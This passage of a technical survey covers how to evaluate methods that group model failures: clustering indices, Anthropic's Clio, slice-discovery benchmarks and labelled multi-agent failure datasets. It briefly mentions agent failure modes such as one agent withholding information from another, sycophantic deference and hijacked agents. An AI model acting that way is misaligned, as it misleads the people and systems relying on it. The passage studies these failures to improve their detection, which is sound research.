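Fränti notes that when groups differ in size, the ARI mainly reflects agreement on the largest ones. Suppose 100 failures consist of 90 of a common type and five each of two rare types. A system that finds the common type but merges the two rare ones has an ARI of 0.98, while one that finds both rare types but splits the common one in half has an ARI of 0.27. Someone looking for rare failures would prefer the second system despite its much lower score.

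NMI can be too high when there are many clusters. Fränti gives an example with 100 true clusters in which an algorithm misplaced 18 and still had an NMI of 0.96. He recommends counting misplaced clusters instead, because the result is easy to interpret. That count ignores smaller errors in assigning items to clusters.

The ground truth itself can also change which answers an index favours. Lei, Bezdek and colleagues (2016), in *Ground Truth Bias in External Cluster Validity Indices*, studied this by comparing labelled groupings of 100,000 items with random clusters, which should all do equally badly. Let P be the probability that two random items share a class, and Q the probability that they share a cluster. If the two groupings are unrelated, the expected Rand index is

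PQ + (1 − P)(1 − Q) = (1 − P) + (2P − 1)Q

If items are assigned to clusters at random, the expected Rand index is 1 − P + Q(2P − 1), where P is the probability that two items share a class and Q is the probability that they share a cluster. Adding more clusters of equal size makes Q smaller, which raises the index if P is below one half and lowers it if P is above one half. With five equal classes, P is 0.2 and the index rises from 0.50 for two clusters to 0.76 for 15. If one class contains 80% of the items and four others contain 5% each, P is 0.65 and the index falls from 0.50 to 0.37 over the same range.

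Of the 26 indices that Lei and colleagues tested, five changed direction in this way, and all five were the Rand index or functions of it. The ARI did not, except in a special test in which every candidate grouping copied one labelled class exactly and scattered the other items at random. In that test, whether the ARI favoured more or fewer clusters depended on the sizes of the remaining classes. A real system might behave similarly if it finds one obvious type of failure and groups the rest poorly. The effect is small, however. As the number of clusters goes from two to 15, the value given by the formula rises from about 0.21 to 0.27 with one set of labels and falls from about 0.28 to 0.23 with the other.

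### Class labels may not mark clusters

A better index does not help if the labels are the wrong standard for judging clusters. Zhang, Zhong and Yuan (2019), in *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, argue that they often are when researchers test clustering on data made for classification. A class label records a property of each item, whereas clustering depends on how items lie relative to one another.

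They illustrate this with three separate clouds of points on a plane, one with its own label and two that share a label. K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, had an ARI of 0.499 with k = 3. With k = 2, it merged the two clouds that share a label and had an ARI of 1.000. A researcher who chose k by maximising the ARI would therefore choose k = 2, which merges two visibly separate clouds.

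Classes can also overlap. In a sample of 400 people, the heights and weights of men and women form nearly a single cloud. Treating it as one cluster gives an ARI of 0, while splitting it in two with k-means gives 0.569. Both problems appear in wrist-sensor recordings of people going up and down stairs. The descents form two dense regions, one of which overlaps the ascents. K-means found two clear clusters, but its ARI was −0.070.

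Zhang and colleagues also estimate how likely overlap is. If k classes are circles of radius r at random positions in a square of width w, the probability that no two overlap is roughly

p = exp(−2πr²k(k − 1) / w²)

If classes are circles placed at random in a square, each with a radius of 1% of the square's width, the chance that none overlap is about 95% for ten classes but only 21% for 50. The calculation is only illustrative, because real classes are not randomly placed circles and can usually be separated using more than two features.

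Classification data creates another difficulty because every item normally has a class, even if it resembles no other item. Suppose a system recovers two classes of six failures each, except that it puts one odd failure from each class in its own group. Its ARI drops from 1 to 0.69, although a developer may want odd failures set aside.

These examples show that classes and dense regions can differ, but not that dense regions are the better standard. Zhang and colleagues judge the right answer by eye and with measures that give higher scores to compact, well-separated groups, but a user may want a different grouping. One of their datasets, which contains measurements of 310 orthopaedic patients, labels both disk hernia and spondylolisthesis "abnormal". A surgeon needs to separate the two conditions, but the single label may be enough for a clinic that only decides whom to refer.

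### Labels that encode a purpose

The main defence of labelled tests is that labels are a legitimate standard if they record the distinctions a user cares about. Lei and colleagues describe an expert's labels as marking the structure that most interests the expert. Tiffeau-Mayer gives the example of grouping patients by measurements taken on admission to hospital and comparing the groups with the patients' later outcomes. A doctor who wants to predict those outcomes has good reason to reject a clustering that is unrelated to them, even if its clusters look neat.

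On this view, no grouping is best for every purpose. Luu (2011), in *Approach to Evaluating Clustering Using Classification Labelled Data*, used labelled data to compare common clustering algorithms and found that each did better than the others in some cases. The ARI of −0.10 in the earlier example is therefore a fair measure of grouping by file type if the user needs to separate missing reports from wrong totals, but it is irrelevant if the user wants to know which files cause trouble.

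This defence works best when the purpose is known in advance. If labels record the repair that each failure needs, a system that groups failures needing different repairs is bad for assigning work to engineers. But Tiffeau-Mayer's parsimony score assumes that the classes capture all the meaningful structure in the data, so that any further division is unnecessary. People who search for unknown failures assume that the classes miss some of that structure. If their system divides "missing report" into two faults nobody had distinguished, its score falls, even though it was built to find such faults.

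Someone therefore has to look at the clusters that don't match. Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek (2011), in *Evaluation of Multiple Clustering Solutions*, propose a system intended to bring automatic scoring closer to a human researcher's judgement, though they don't claim it resolves every open issue.

### Clio and the 94% result

Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to find patterns in conversations with its chatbot, Claude, including uses and risks that nobody had anticipated. A model summarises each conversation, and Clio turns the summaries into vectors and groups them with k-means. Another model names the groups and organises them into broader categories.

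Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations they had created from known topics. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics within each. Claude then wrote several requests for each topic, with random variations in length, tone and language, and continued each conversation as if a real user had asked. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. The researchers made another 19,488 in the same way from 18 categories of concerning requests, such as advice on academic cheating.

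Clio summarised the conversations and formed its lowest-level clusters without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave it the list of 20 categories and had it assign each cluster to the best-fitting one. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy on the concerning conversations was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's evasiveness, both when writing and when analysing these conversations, and partly to overlap between the categories.

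The 94% measures whether the summaries and small clusters preserve enough information to sort conversations into a known list of categories. This check is useful because a cluster that mixed tax advice with poetry would put many conversations in the wrong category. But like purity, it does not penalise splitting a topic, since Clio can assign any number of small clusters to the same category. If every conversation had its own cluster, the test would be classification with 20 given labels.

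Finding an unknown topic is a different task for three reasons:

- Nobody can supply the name of an unknown topic. In the test, Clio had only to choose among the 20 correct names, whereas in a real search it has to form a distinct group and describe it well enough for an analyst to notice.
- An unknown topic may be rare. The test categories contain almost a thousand conversations each on average. If 20 conversations about a new kind of misuse vanished into other clusters, accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. In real use, Clio also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, to protect privacy.
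- Real conversations are messier. Claude wrote each synthetic one around a chosen topic, but when staff checked summaries of real conversations, the main problem was long ones with several topics, from which the summary sometimes left out requests.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without giving it the categories, which is closer to a real search. They compared its groups with the known topics by inspection and found most of the groups sensible. Clio put most health questions under health and fitness advice, for example, but it put many geopolitics questions in a group for explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems, where an analyst interested in geopolitics might never look.

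Reviewers also manually checked 5,904 cluster assignments in real data and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but it does not show how many important patterns Clio missed. Using Clio, Anthropic also found and banned a network of automated accounts that was generating spam for search engines. Although this is a single case, it is more direct evidence than the 94% that Clio can discover things.

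### Human groupings and synthetic ones

Clio's quantitative test used only synthetic data. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) tested a failure-clustering method on both real and synthetic errors, and the results for the two were very different.

In their method, a language model first reads each failed output and writes a short explanation of the most important problem. It then goes through the explanations one at a time and either adds each to an existing type of error or creates a new type. The researchers call this cumulative clustering. They compared it with direct prompting, in which the model gets all the explanations at once.

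The real test used language model outputs on 12 datasets, including translation, school mathematics and medical questions. The researchers wrote an explanation for each of 297 errors and grouped the errors within each dataset. They left out errors with several causes and allowed at most eight examples of the same problem per dataset.

For the synthetic test, they listed error types, decided how often each should occur, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword each type that many times. They used these rewordings in place of the explanations. The evaluator therefore knows the correct grouping, as with classifier errors that have a planted cause. The table gives the average ARI.

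| Method | Human groupings | Synthetic groupings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, cumulative | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, cumulative | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, cumulative | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, direct | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| K-means on text vectors | 0.05 | 0.44 |

All but one of these methods did far better on the synthetic data, which suggests that the synthetic test is easier. The exception was direct prompting with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, and direct prompting broke down with weaker models and larger datasets. The synthetic test is easier partly because it doesn't require explaining the errors. Every synthetic text correctly describes its error type, whereas GPT-4o's explanations of real errors matched the human ones only 66.3% of the time. Some of its explanations were illogical. For example, an automatic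 check had rejected one answer for lacking the expected text, and GPT-4o blamed extra information in the answer, which cannot make such a check fail.

Rewording also removes most of the decisions that make grouping hard. If GPT-4o rewords "the answer is in the wrong language" ten times, all ten versions mean nearly the same thing, so a system can group them by recognising paraphrases. It doesn't have to determine whether a wrong language and a wrong format are one type of error or two, because the researchers set the level of detail when they wrote the list. Real errors don't come with such a list, and a single output from an agent or chatbot may have a cause, a symptom and a context that each suggest a different grouping.

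GPT-4o both wrote the synthetic texts and grouped them, but this probably matters less, since Gemini did about as well or better. Bad explanations can't account for the whole gap. On school mathematics, GPT-4o's explanations matched the human ones 88% of the time, yet the ARI was only 0.04. This score is imprecise because the dataset has only 17 errors, but the result shows that a system can mostly agree with people about individual errors and still group them quite differently.

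The results also varied a lot between datasets. The ARI was 0.41 for turning pizza orders into structured data and 0.00 for two sets of forum questions. On the pizza orders, GPT-4o disagreed with the labels by merging "Wrong topping" and "Wrong variables" into a single type, "Entity Mislabeling". This may not be a mistake, depending on whether the two errors need different repairs.

Chirkova and colleagues conclude that their method can produce reports that resemble those of human annotators, but an average ARI of 0.14 is weak support. They also matched the system's clusters to the human ones and had another model judge whether the descriptions meant the same thing. Average agreement was 0.33 on real data and 0.70 on synthetic data. The resemblance is therefore limited, at least for these models, though newer ones may explain and group errors better.

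Chirkova and colleagues do not report how well people agree with one another on the groupings, so it is hard to judge how bad 0.14 is. They had a person check 50 of the comparisons between human and model explanations, and strong commercial models agreed with that person 85% to 90% of the time. This supports using a model to compare explanations, but it does not show whether two people would sort the same errors into the same groups.

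To find out, two people could group the errors independently and compute their ARI, much as researchers check agreement on labels for agent failures. If the two people's ARI were 0.2, the system would agree with one person almost as well as another person does, but if it were 0.8, the system would be doing badly. In the example of the 12 failures, an annotator who sorted by what the user saw and one who sorted by file type would have an ARI of −0.10, so a system that matched either of them perfectly would score −0.10 against the other.

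## Planting weak spots in image classifiers

Nobody knows the correct way to group a model's real errors, so evaluators of image classifiers often choose a group of images in advance and make a model fail on it. They then check whether a search for weak spots finds that group.

A slice is a subset of a dataset whose members share a feature, and slice discovery is the search for slices on which a model does much worse than on the rest of the data. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifiers for collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These classifiers often made mistakes on X-rays of patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening.

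A slice discovery method takes the inputs, their correct labels and the model's predictions, and returns groups of cases. It is not given the features that define these groups. The model should do badly on each group, and the cases in it should share a feature that a person can name. A random sample of errors meets only the first requirement. People can also look through the errors themselves, but Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022) warns that this is difficult and slow when a dataset is large and varied.

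Domino is a slice discovery method that uses a model such as CLIP to turn each image into a vector. It then looks for clusters of images with similar vectors, the same correct label and the same prediction, so a cluster might contain one kind of false alarm. Domino names each cluster by finding the phrase whose vector best matches what sets the cluster apart from its class.

### Creating a slice and checking whether a method finds it

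Eyuboglu and colleagues wanted to compare methods on many slices with known answers. They generated each test as follows:

1. Take a dataset with detailed labels, such as CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities and 40 labelled attributes.
2. Choose what the model has to predict, and choose another attribute or a subclass to define the slice.
3. Build a training set that is likely to make a model fail on the slice.
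4. Train a model and keep the test only if its accuracy is at least 10 percentage points lower on the slice than outside it.
5. Run the slice discovery method on validation data, apply the groups it has learned to fresh test data, and compare them with the hidden slice labels.

They used three ways of making a model fail, based on weak spots that other researchers had reported.

| Type of slice | What the evaluator does | Range | Example |
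|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Keeps only a few images of a subclass | 1% to 10% of its class | Photographs taken at night |
| Correlated | Selects images so that the target tends to occur with another attribute | Correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 | Collapsed lungs and chest drains |
| Noisily labelled | Gives some images of a subclass the wrong label | 1% to 30% of the subclass | Street signs labelled by people from another country |

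Suppose a training set has 1,000 X-rays, where half show a collapsed lung and half show a drain. At a correlation of 0.6, 400 X-rays show both and 400 show neither. The other 200 show only one of the two, and these form the slice. A model that detects collapsed lungs only by the presence of a drain classifies the first 800 correctly and misclassifies all 200 in the slice.

The evaluator can also simulate a model by drawing its predictions at random, which gives exact control over its accuracy. For ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the simulated model right 40% of the time on the slice and 75% elsewhere.

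The framework has 1,235 tests with trained models. Of these, 984 use CelebA or ImageNet, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A slice counts as identified if the precision of a discovered group exceeds a chosen threshold, so the 36% depends on that threshold. Domino also ranked the slice's exact name, or a synonym, first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of the photograph tests, depending on the type of slice.

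On correlated slices in photographs, Domino did worse than a baseline that only sorted cases by their correct label and the model's prediction. This makes sense because if a classifier relies on drains, most of its false alarms will be healthy lungs with drains, so listing the false alarms is enough to reveal the problem. Correlated slices make up 706 of the 1,235 tests (57%), so an overall average gives a lot of weight to slices that may not need a sophisticated method to find them.

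Researchers can run many of these tests through dcbench, a public benchmark. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, count 886 public settings, with correlated slices from CelebA and rare and noisily labelled ones from ImageNet. The public settings leave out the medical data. According to dcbench's *Tasks* page, each problem comes with the images, a trained model, its predictions and internal activations, CLIP vectors and the true slice labels for the test set. A solution is a list of predicted slice labels. Everyone gets the same model and vectors, which makes comparisons easier.

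### Precision at 10

Eyuboglu and colleagues score a method by matched precision at 10. For each planted slice, the evaluator finds the discovered group whose ten highest-ranked cases include the most members of that slice:

P₁₀(i) = maxⱼ |Tⱼ ∩ Sᵢ| / 10

Here Sᵢ is planted slice i and Tⱼ is the set of the ten highest-ranked cases in discovered group j. If one group has three members of the slice in its top ten and another has eight, the score is 0.8.

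Scoring a group by its top ten images is reasonable if somebody will look at those ten and try to guess what they share. But the score ignores everything below the top ten. If the planted slice has 500 images and the best group contains only eight of them, all in its top ten, the score is still 0.8, although the group has recovered only 1.6% of the slice. A user who wants to count the failures, or collect them for retraining, would be badly misled.

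A score also needs to be compared with what a crude method would get, such as picking errors at random. Suppose a slice makes up 20% of 1,000 photographs and a simulated model has the accuracies given above. The model makes 120 errors on the slice and 200 elsewhere, so 37.5% of its errors belong to the slice. A group of ten random errors would have a precision of about 0.38 on average. Taking the best of several groups would raise this, so methods that return many groups have an advantage.

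On photographs, Domino worked better with vectors from CLIP, which was trained with captions, than with vectors from BiT, an image model trained without them, but only when the models were simulated. In that case its average precision at 10 was 0.57 with CLIP and 9 points lower with BiT. With trained models, CLIP and BiT vectors did equally well, and both did nearly 15 points better than the classifier's own activations.

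### When a method splits or merges slices

Measuring recall would reveal the missing 492 images, but it requires a rule for matching groups to slices. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, use one that allows a method to split a slice. A discovered group G belongs to a planted slice S if enough of its members are in S:

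|G ∩ S| / |G| ≥ λ

The recall of S is the share of its images that are in at least one of the groups that belong to it. The method has found S if this recall is also at least λ. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices found, and the false discovery rate is the share of groups that belong to no planted slice.

If a model fails on zebras, a detector might split them into two groups, those with people in the picture and those without. Plumb and colleagues give full credit for the pair, whereas a rule requiring one group to cover the zebras on its own might give none.

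Merging is penalized more heavily, but only if λ is high. The table shows three possible results when the evaluator has planted two slices of 100 images each, one of zebras and one of elephants. The top ten images in the merged group are assumed to be half zebras and half elephants.

| Discovered groups | Mean precision at 10 | Slices found, λ = 0.8 | Slices found, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten zebras, ten elephants | 1.0 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
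| Each slice split into two groups of 50 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| One group with all 200 animals | 0.5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The merged group contains every image in both slices, but only half its members belong to each. It therefore counts as finding both slices at a threshold of λ = 0.5 and neither at λ = 0.8, so discovery rates are comparable only between tests that use the same threshold.

Even a good rule fails if the same errors can be divided in different ways. Suppose a model fails on every image that contains a circle, stripes or both. The evaluator might define two slices, "circles" and "stripes without circles", but a method could equally well return "stripes" and "circles without stripes". Both answers cover the same images, yet if the features are independent and equally common, the method gets a discovery rate of zero at λ = 0.8. Plumb and colleagues avoid this in their own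 benchmark by making any two planted slices differ in at least two of the features that define both.

### Weak spots that nobody planted

A model trained to fail on one slice may also fail on others. Suppose an evaluator plants a weakness on images of blond men, and the classifier is also bad at recognising people in hats. A method that returns only the hats has made a correct and useful discovery, but its precision at 10 for the planted slice may be close to zero. Returning both groups would not lower this score, but methods usually return a limited number of groups, so a real weakness that wasn't planted can take the place of the planted one. The hats would count as a mistake in a false discovery rate.

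Eyuboglu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give it as one reason why scores are often lower with trained models than with simulated ones. Their other reason is that trained models tend to have a smaller drop in accuracy on the slice. The scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

Simulated models mostly solve the problem, because their errors outside the slice are random and unlikely to form another coherent group. However, simulated models have no internal activations, so they can't be used to test methods that rely on activations. Their errors may also differ from those of a model that has learned something wrong.

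Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images. Each image has a plain or speckled background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text. A standard neural network, ResNet-18, classifies each image by whether it contains a square. Six to eight features, such as the colour of the circle or the size of the text, vary between the images in a dataset.

The researchers planted one to three weak spots in each model, each defined by five to seven features. One weak spot could be images with a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. They gave every training image in a weak spot the wrong label and kept the test labels correct. Because they generated the images themselves, they knew all the features that could define another weak spot. They confirmed that accuracy was about 99% outside the planted weak spots and close to zero inside them, so any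 others would have to be small.

The false discovery rate can be calculated only because the list of true weak spots is complete. The experiment tested four methods on 100 models, let each method return up to ten groups, and set λ to 0.8. PlaneSpot, the paper's own method, reduces the classifier's activations to two dimensions, adds its confidence in each prediction, and clusters the result.

They also planted weak spots in classifiers of photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. In one test the model had to detect animals, and the planted slices were zebras and elephants with people. The last column gives the results for the 65 of 90 models that learned all the intended weaknesses, with λ lowered to 0.5.

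| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Every method did much worse on photographs, despite the easier threshold. Plumb and colleagues advise against treating SpotCheck's discovery rates as estimates of performance on realistic images. They also couldn't calculate a false discovery rate on COCO, because the models probably had natural weak spots as well as the planted ones.

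The benchmark is more useful for showing what makes weak spots hard to find. All four methods did worse when a model had more weak spots, and much of their failure came from merging several into one group. This is a concern for earlier benchmarks, which mostly planted one weak spot per model. All except Spotlight also did worse when weak spots were narrowly defined. Plumb and colleagues found both effects again on COCO when they varied either the number or the narrowness of weak spots and held the other constant.

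Settings also affected which slices a method found. Two versions of Spotlight had nearly the same average result, but one was better at finding broad slices and the other at finding narrow ones. The researchers tuned every method on 20 extra models with known weak spots, an advantage that someone with a real model would not have.

It is also unclear whether these planted weaknesses resemble natural ones, a question Plumb and colleagues leave open. Wrong labels can teach a model to misclassify almost every image in a slice, while a natural weakness may lower accuracy only modestly.

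Rankings also differ between the benchmarks. PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck, but when Yu and colleagues ran it on dcbench, it came last of four methods, with a precision at 10 of 18% on rare slices against 53% for Domino. The tests use different images and measures, so each result could be right for its own setting. Domino and PlaneSpot each did well in the tests their own inventors designed, perhaps partly because researchers know their own method best. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) sensibly uses both benchmarks to test another method.

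### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Before a developer can fix the model, somebody has to look at the listed images and form a hypothesis, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow". *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slice discovery helps people form correct hypotheses. The team included Plumb and others who had developed PlaneSpot.

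The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs without planting any weak spots, so any it had were natural. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on test photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and took each method's top four groups for each object. For a baseline, they made groups of random photographs in which the model had missed the object. This gave 60 groups, 20 each from Domino, PlaneSpot and the baseline.

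The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning or computer vision. Each saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source a group came from. For each group, the participant looked at up to 20 images, wrote one hypothesis describing where the model did badly, marked the images that fitted it, and rated how hard it was to write. Three people saw each group, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

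To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search the test photographs for images that fitted its description. They looked through the 80 closest matches and kept up to 40 that did fit the description. They required at least 15 images per hypothesis, and found enough for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object.

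| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Participants found the groups from both methods easier to describe than random errors. But only Domino's groups led to a statistically significant increase in correct hypotheses over random errors. The difference between Domino and PlaneSpot fell just short of significance, and PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could well be due to chance.

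The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers checked the hypotheses. When they used accuracy on all images of the object as the comparison, instead of accuracy on a sample, Domino's figure fell to 53% and the baseline's to 20%. When they also changed the search to favour images matching the distinctive part of the description, the figures rose to 89% and 48%. Domino ranked first and random errors last each time, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

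The number of images in a group that matched a hypothesis barely predicted whether the hypothesis was correct (correlation 0.06). Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

Slice discovery methods can mislead users because they look for errors. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method may return the other 10%, and a user who sees 20 misclassified zebras with people will naturally conclude that the model is bad at all such pictures. That conclusion is wrong, even though the images form a coherent group. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise users to test every hypothesis on new images before acting on it.

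People also drew different conclusions from the same images. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three disagreed for 30%. In one case of agreement, everyone wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza.

These results weaken the case for treating a high benchmark score as evidence that a method is useful in practice. A precision at 10 of 1.0 means that the top ten images all belong to a planted slice, whose weakness the evaluator has already confirmed. Natural weak spots have no such confirmation, and the same ten images might suggest several descriptions, some of them false. Benchmark rankings may not hold in practice either, since PlaneSpot found more planted slices than Domino on COCO but led to fewer correct hypotheses here.

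The study measures only whether the hypotheses were correct. A method could help people form three correct hypotheses and leave ten serious weak spots undiscovered, so planted slices are still useful for measuring what a method misses. The participants were also students looking at everyday photographs, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might recognise a meaningful pattern where a student would guess.

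### Scoring without planted slices

Yu and colleagues try to measure whether a group is coherent without any slice labels. They link each image to its k nearest neighbours, using vectors from a model such as CLIP, and define the manifold compactness of a group G as

MC(G) = (1/|G|) Σ qᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of images in the group, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the k nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. Compactness is therefore the average number of an image's k nearest neighbours that are in the group. With k = 10, a compactness of 6 means that, on average, six of an image's ten nearest neighbours are in the group. Larger groups tend to include more of each image's neighbours, so Yu and colleagues compare groups of the same size.

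Compactness needs no list of planted weak spots, so it doesn't penalise a method for finding others. Yu and colleagues support the measure with results from dcbench, where compactness and precision usually ranked four methods in the same order. The exception was correlated slices, where Spotlight had higher compactness than Domino but lower precision.

They also built a method, MCSD, that searches directly for compact groups with high losses. It had the best precision at 10 on all three types of slice in dcbench, with 47% on correlated, 61% on rare and 61% on noisily labelled slices, against 36%, 53% and 52% for Domino. These results are better evidence for the method than its high compactness scores, because it was designed to maximise compactness.

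MCSD also found plausible natural weak spots. For a hair colour classifier, it returned pictures of blond men, which the model classified correctly 34% of the time, compared with 76% for all blond people. For a pedestrian detector used in self-driving cars, it returned night scenes. But the 34% covers only the pictures MCSD returned, and because the method selects errors, these may be the hardest pictures of blond men. Another reason for caution is that coherent groups in the human study were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis.

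Other recent methods are still scored by precision at 10. *SOTA Error slice discovery benchmarks and papers with code*, Wizwand's online collection of published results, lists CB-SLICE as the leading method on four datasets, with scores of 92% on CelebA and 100% on MNIST-Sum. The list is a secondary source and doesn't show that competing methods ran under the same conditions. Also, a better method couldn't score higher than CB-SLICE on MNIST-Sum.

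Another way to test the discovered groups is to check whether they help repair the model. A developer can collect more images like those in a group, or give the group more weight in training, then measure accuracy again on fresh data. Yu and colleagues tested whether their groups could improve the original models. Repair is closer to what developers want than agreement with hidden labels, and a method can score well on this test by finding a weakness that nobody planted.

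However, a successful repair doesn't prove that a group was coherent. Extra training on random errors might help too, so a fair test needs random errors as a baseline, as in the human study. The developer also has to check the rest of the data. Plumb and colleagues cite experiments in which repairing one weak spot often made a model worse on others, which an evaluator would have missed by measuring accuracy only on the repaired slice.

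## Labelled failures in the records of AI agents

To get labelled failures for testing agent monitors, researchers either collect failed trajectories and have people or models record what happened, or insert errors into successful ones.

### Annotating real failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which several language models share a task, and presents a list of failures called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Expert annotators started without categories and read more than 150 trajectories, writing down the problems they saw until new trajectories showed no new kinds of problem. Annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements, and added, merged, split or reworded categories until they agreed.

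The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. For example, repeating a completed step counts as a design flaw, and withholding information from another agent as misalignment.

Agreement between the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects the observed agreement pₒ for the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

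κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when a failure is rare. If two annotators each mark a failure in 10% of trajectories at random, they agree on 82% of trajectories, mostly that the failure is absent. An observed agreement of 94% then gives a kappa of only 0.67.

The high kappa of 0.88 shows that these annotators applied the definitions consistently. They had worked on the definitions together, so someone who only reads the finished list might agree with them less. Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label a larger collection of more than 1,600 trajectories. The model's labels had a kappa of 0.77 with the human labels.

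A MAST label gives the kind of failure, but a developer also needs to know where the failure started. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which labels the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The decisive step is the earliest one at which correcting the agent's action would have made the task succeed. If one agent misreads a figure at step 4 and another puts it in the report at step 9, the log is labelled with the first agent and step 4.

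This definition requires annotators to judge what would have happened after a correction. It also assumes that correcting one error is enough to save the task. If two independent errors would each ruin the task, correcting only one does not save it, so neither counts as decisive.

The labels take a long time to produce. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a benchmark of hijacked agents, puts the labelling of Who&When at about 85 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. Automated methods did badly on Who&When in 2025, with best results of 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step.

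### Why a saturated taxonomy can be incomplete

Annotators who stop when more data adds no new categories are relying on saturation. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly saturation occurs. They collected 3,211 failed trajectories in which several agents debated an answer over two or more rounds. The tasks included medical questions, finance, ethics and coding.

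The researchers specified six broad categories in advance, such as failures to reach a sound consensus and failures to recover from an error. A language model summarised each trajectory and suggested short tags for what went wrong. Models then sorted the tags into the broad categories, clustered the tags that did not fit, and proposed more specific labels. The researchers also did some cleaning by hand. This produced 26 specific labels, three of which they divided further.

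To measure saturation, they drew random samples of the trajectories and counted how many of the labels appeared in each. Fifty trajectories were enough to find all six broad categories, but finding the specific labels took many more.

| Trajectories sampled | Specific labels recovered, on average |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

The quick recovery of the broad categories is expected, because even the least common one occurs in 456 of the trajectories (14%). Only about one in 2,000 random samples of 50 trajectories would miss it. The specific labels that take longest to recover are very rare. Refusal to revise an answer occurs in five trajectories, and sycophancy, meaning an agent defers to others without judging for itself, occurs in one. A sample of 2,000 has only a 62% chance of including that one trajectory.

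The curve reaches 100% by construction, because the researchers made the list from the same 3,211 trajectories. It shows how much data is needed to find the listed labels again, but it cannot show how many failures are missing from the list.

A failure may be too rare to have occurred in the sample. One that affects one trajectory in 10,000 has only about a 27% chance of appearing among 3,211. Statisticians can estimate how much remains unseen from the number of types seen exactly once, since many such types suggest that there are more to find. But the model that consolidated the clusters had instructions to drop tiny one-off labels, which removes the evidence this estimate needs. Sycophancy stayed on the final list with a single trajectory, so the model did not drop every rare label, but the list does not show how many it dropped.

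An annotator may also miss a failure, as the model judge in *Hodoscope* did. More trajectories don't help if the same annotator misses the same problem each time.

Finally, a taxonomy built from one system's failures can miss those that occur in others. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks with equivalent but differently organised tools. In one version, an agent had to open a transaction, enter each value separately and then commit the change. Many agents broke this procedure, for instance by never committing. That failure cannot occur with tools that make the change in a single call, so a taxonomy could be saturated on those tools and still lack it. Pitre and colleagues similarly expect new failures in settings they did not cover, such as long tasks in which agents work through shared files.

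Their check with human readers is better evidence of coverage than the saturation curve. Three annotators described the problems in each of 200 failed trajectories before seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they identified, 98.1% fitted a broad category and 93.4% fitted a specific label. This check is also limited to errors that people notice.

### Auditing the labels

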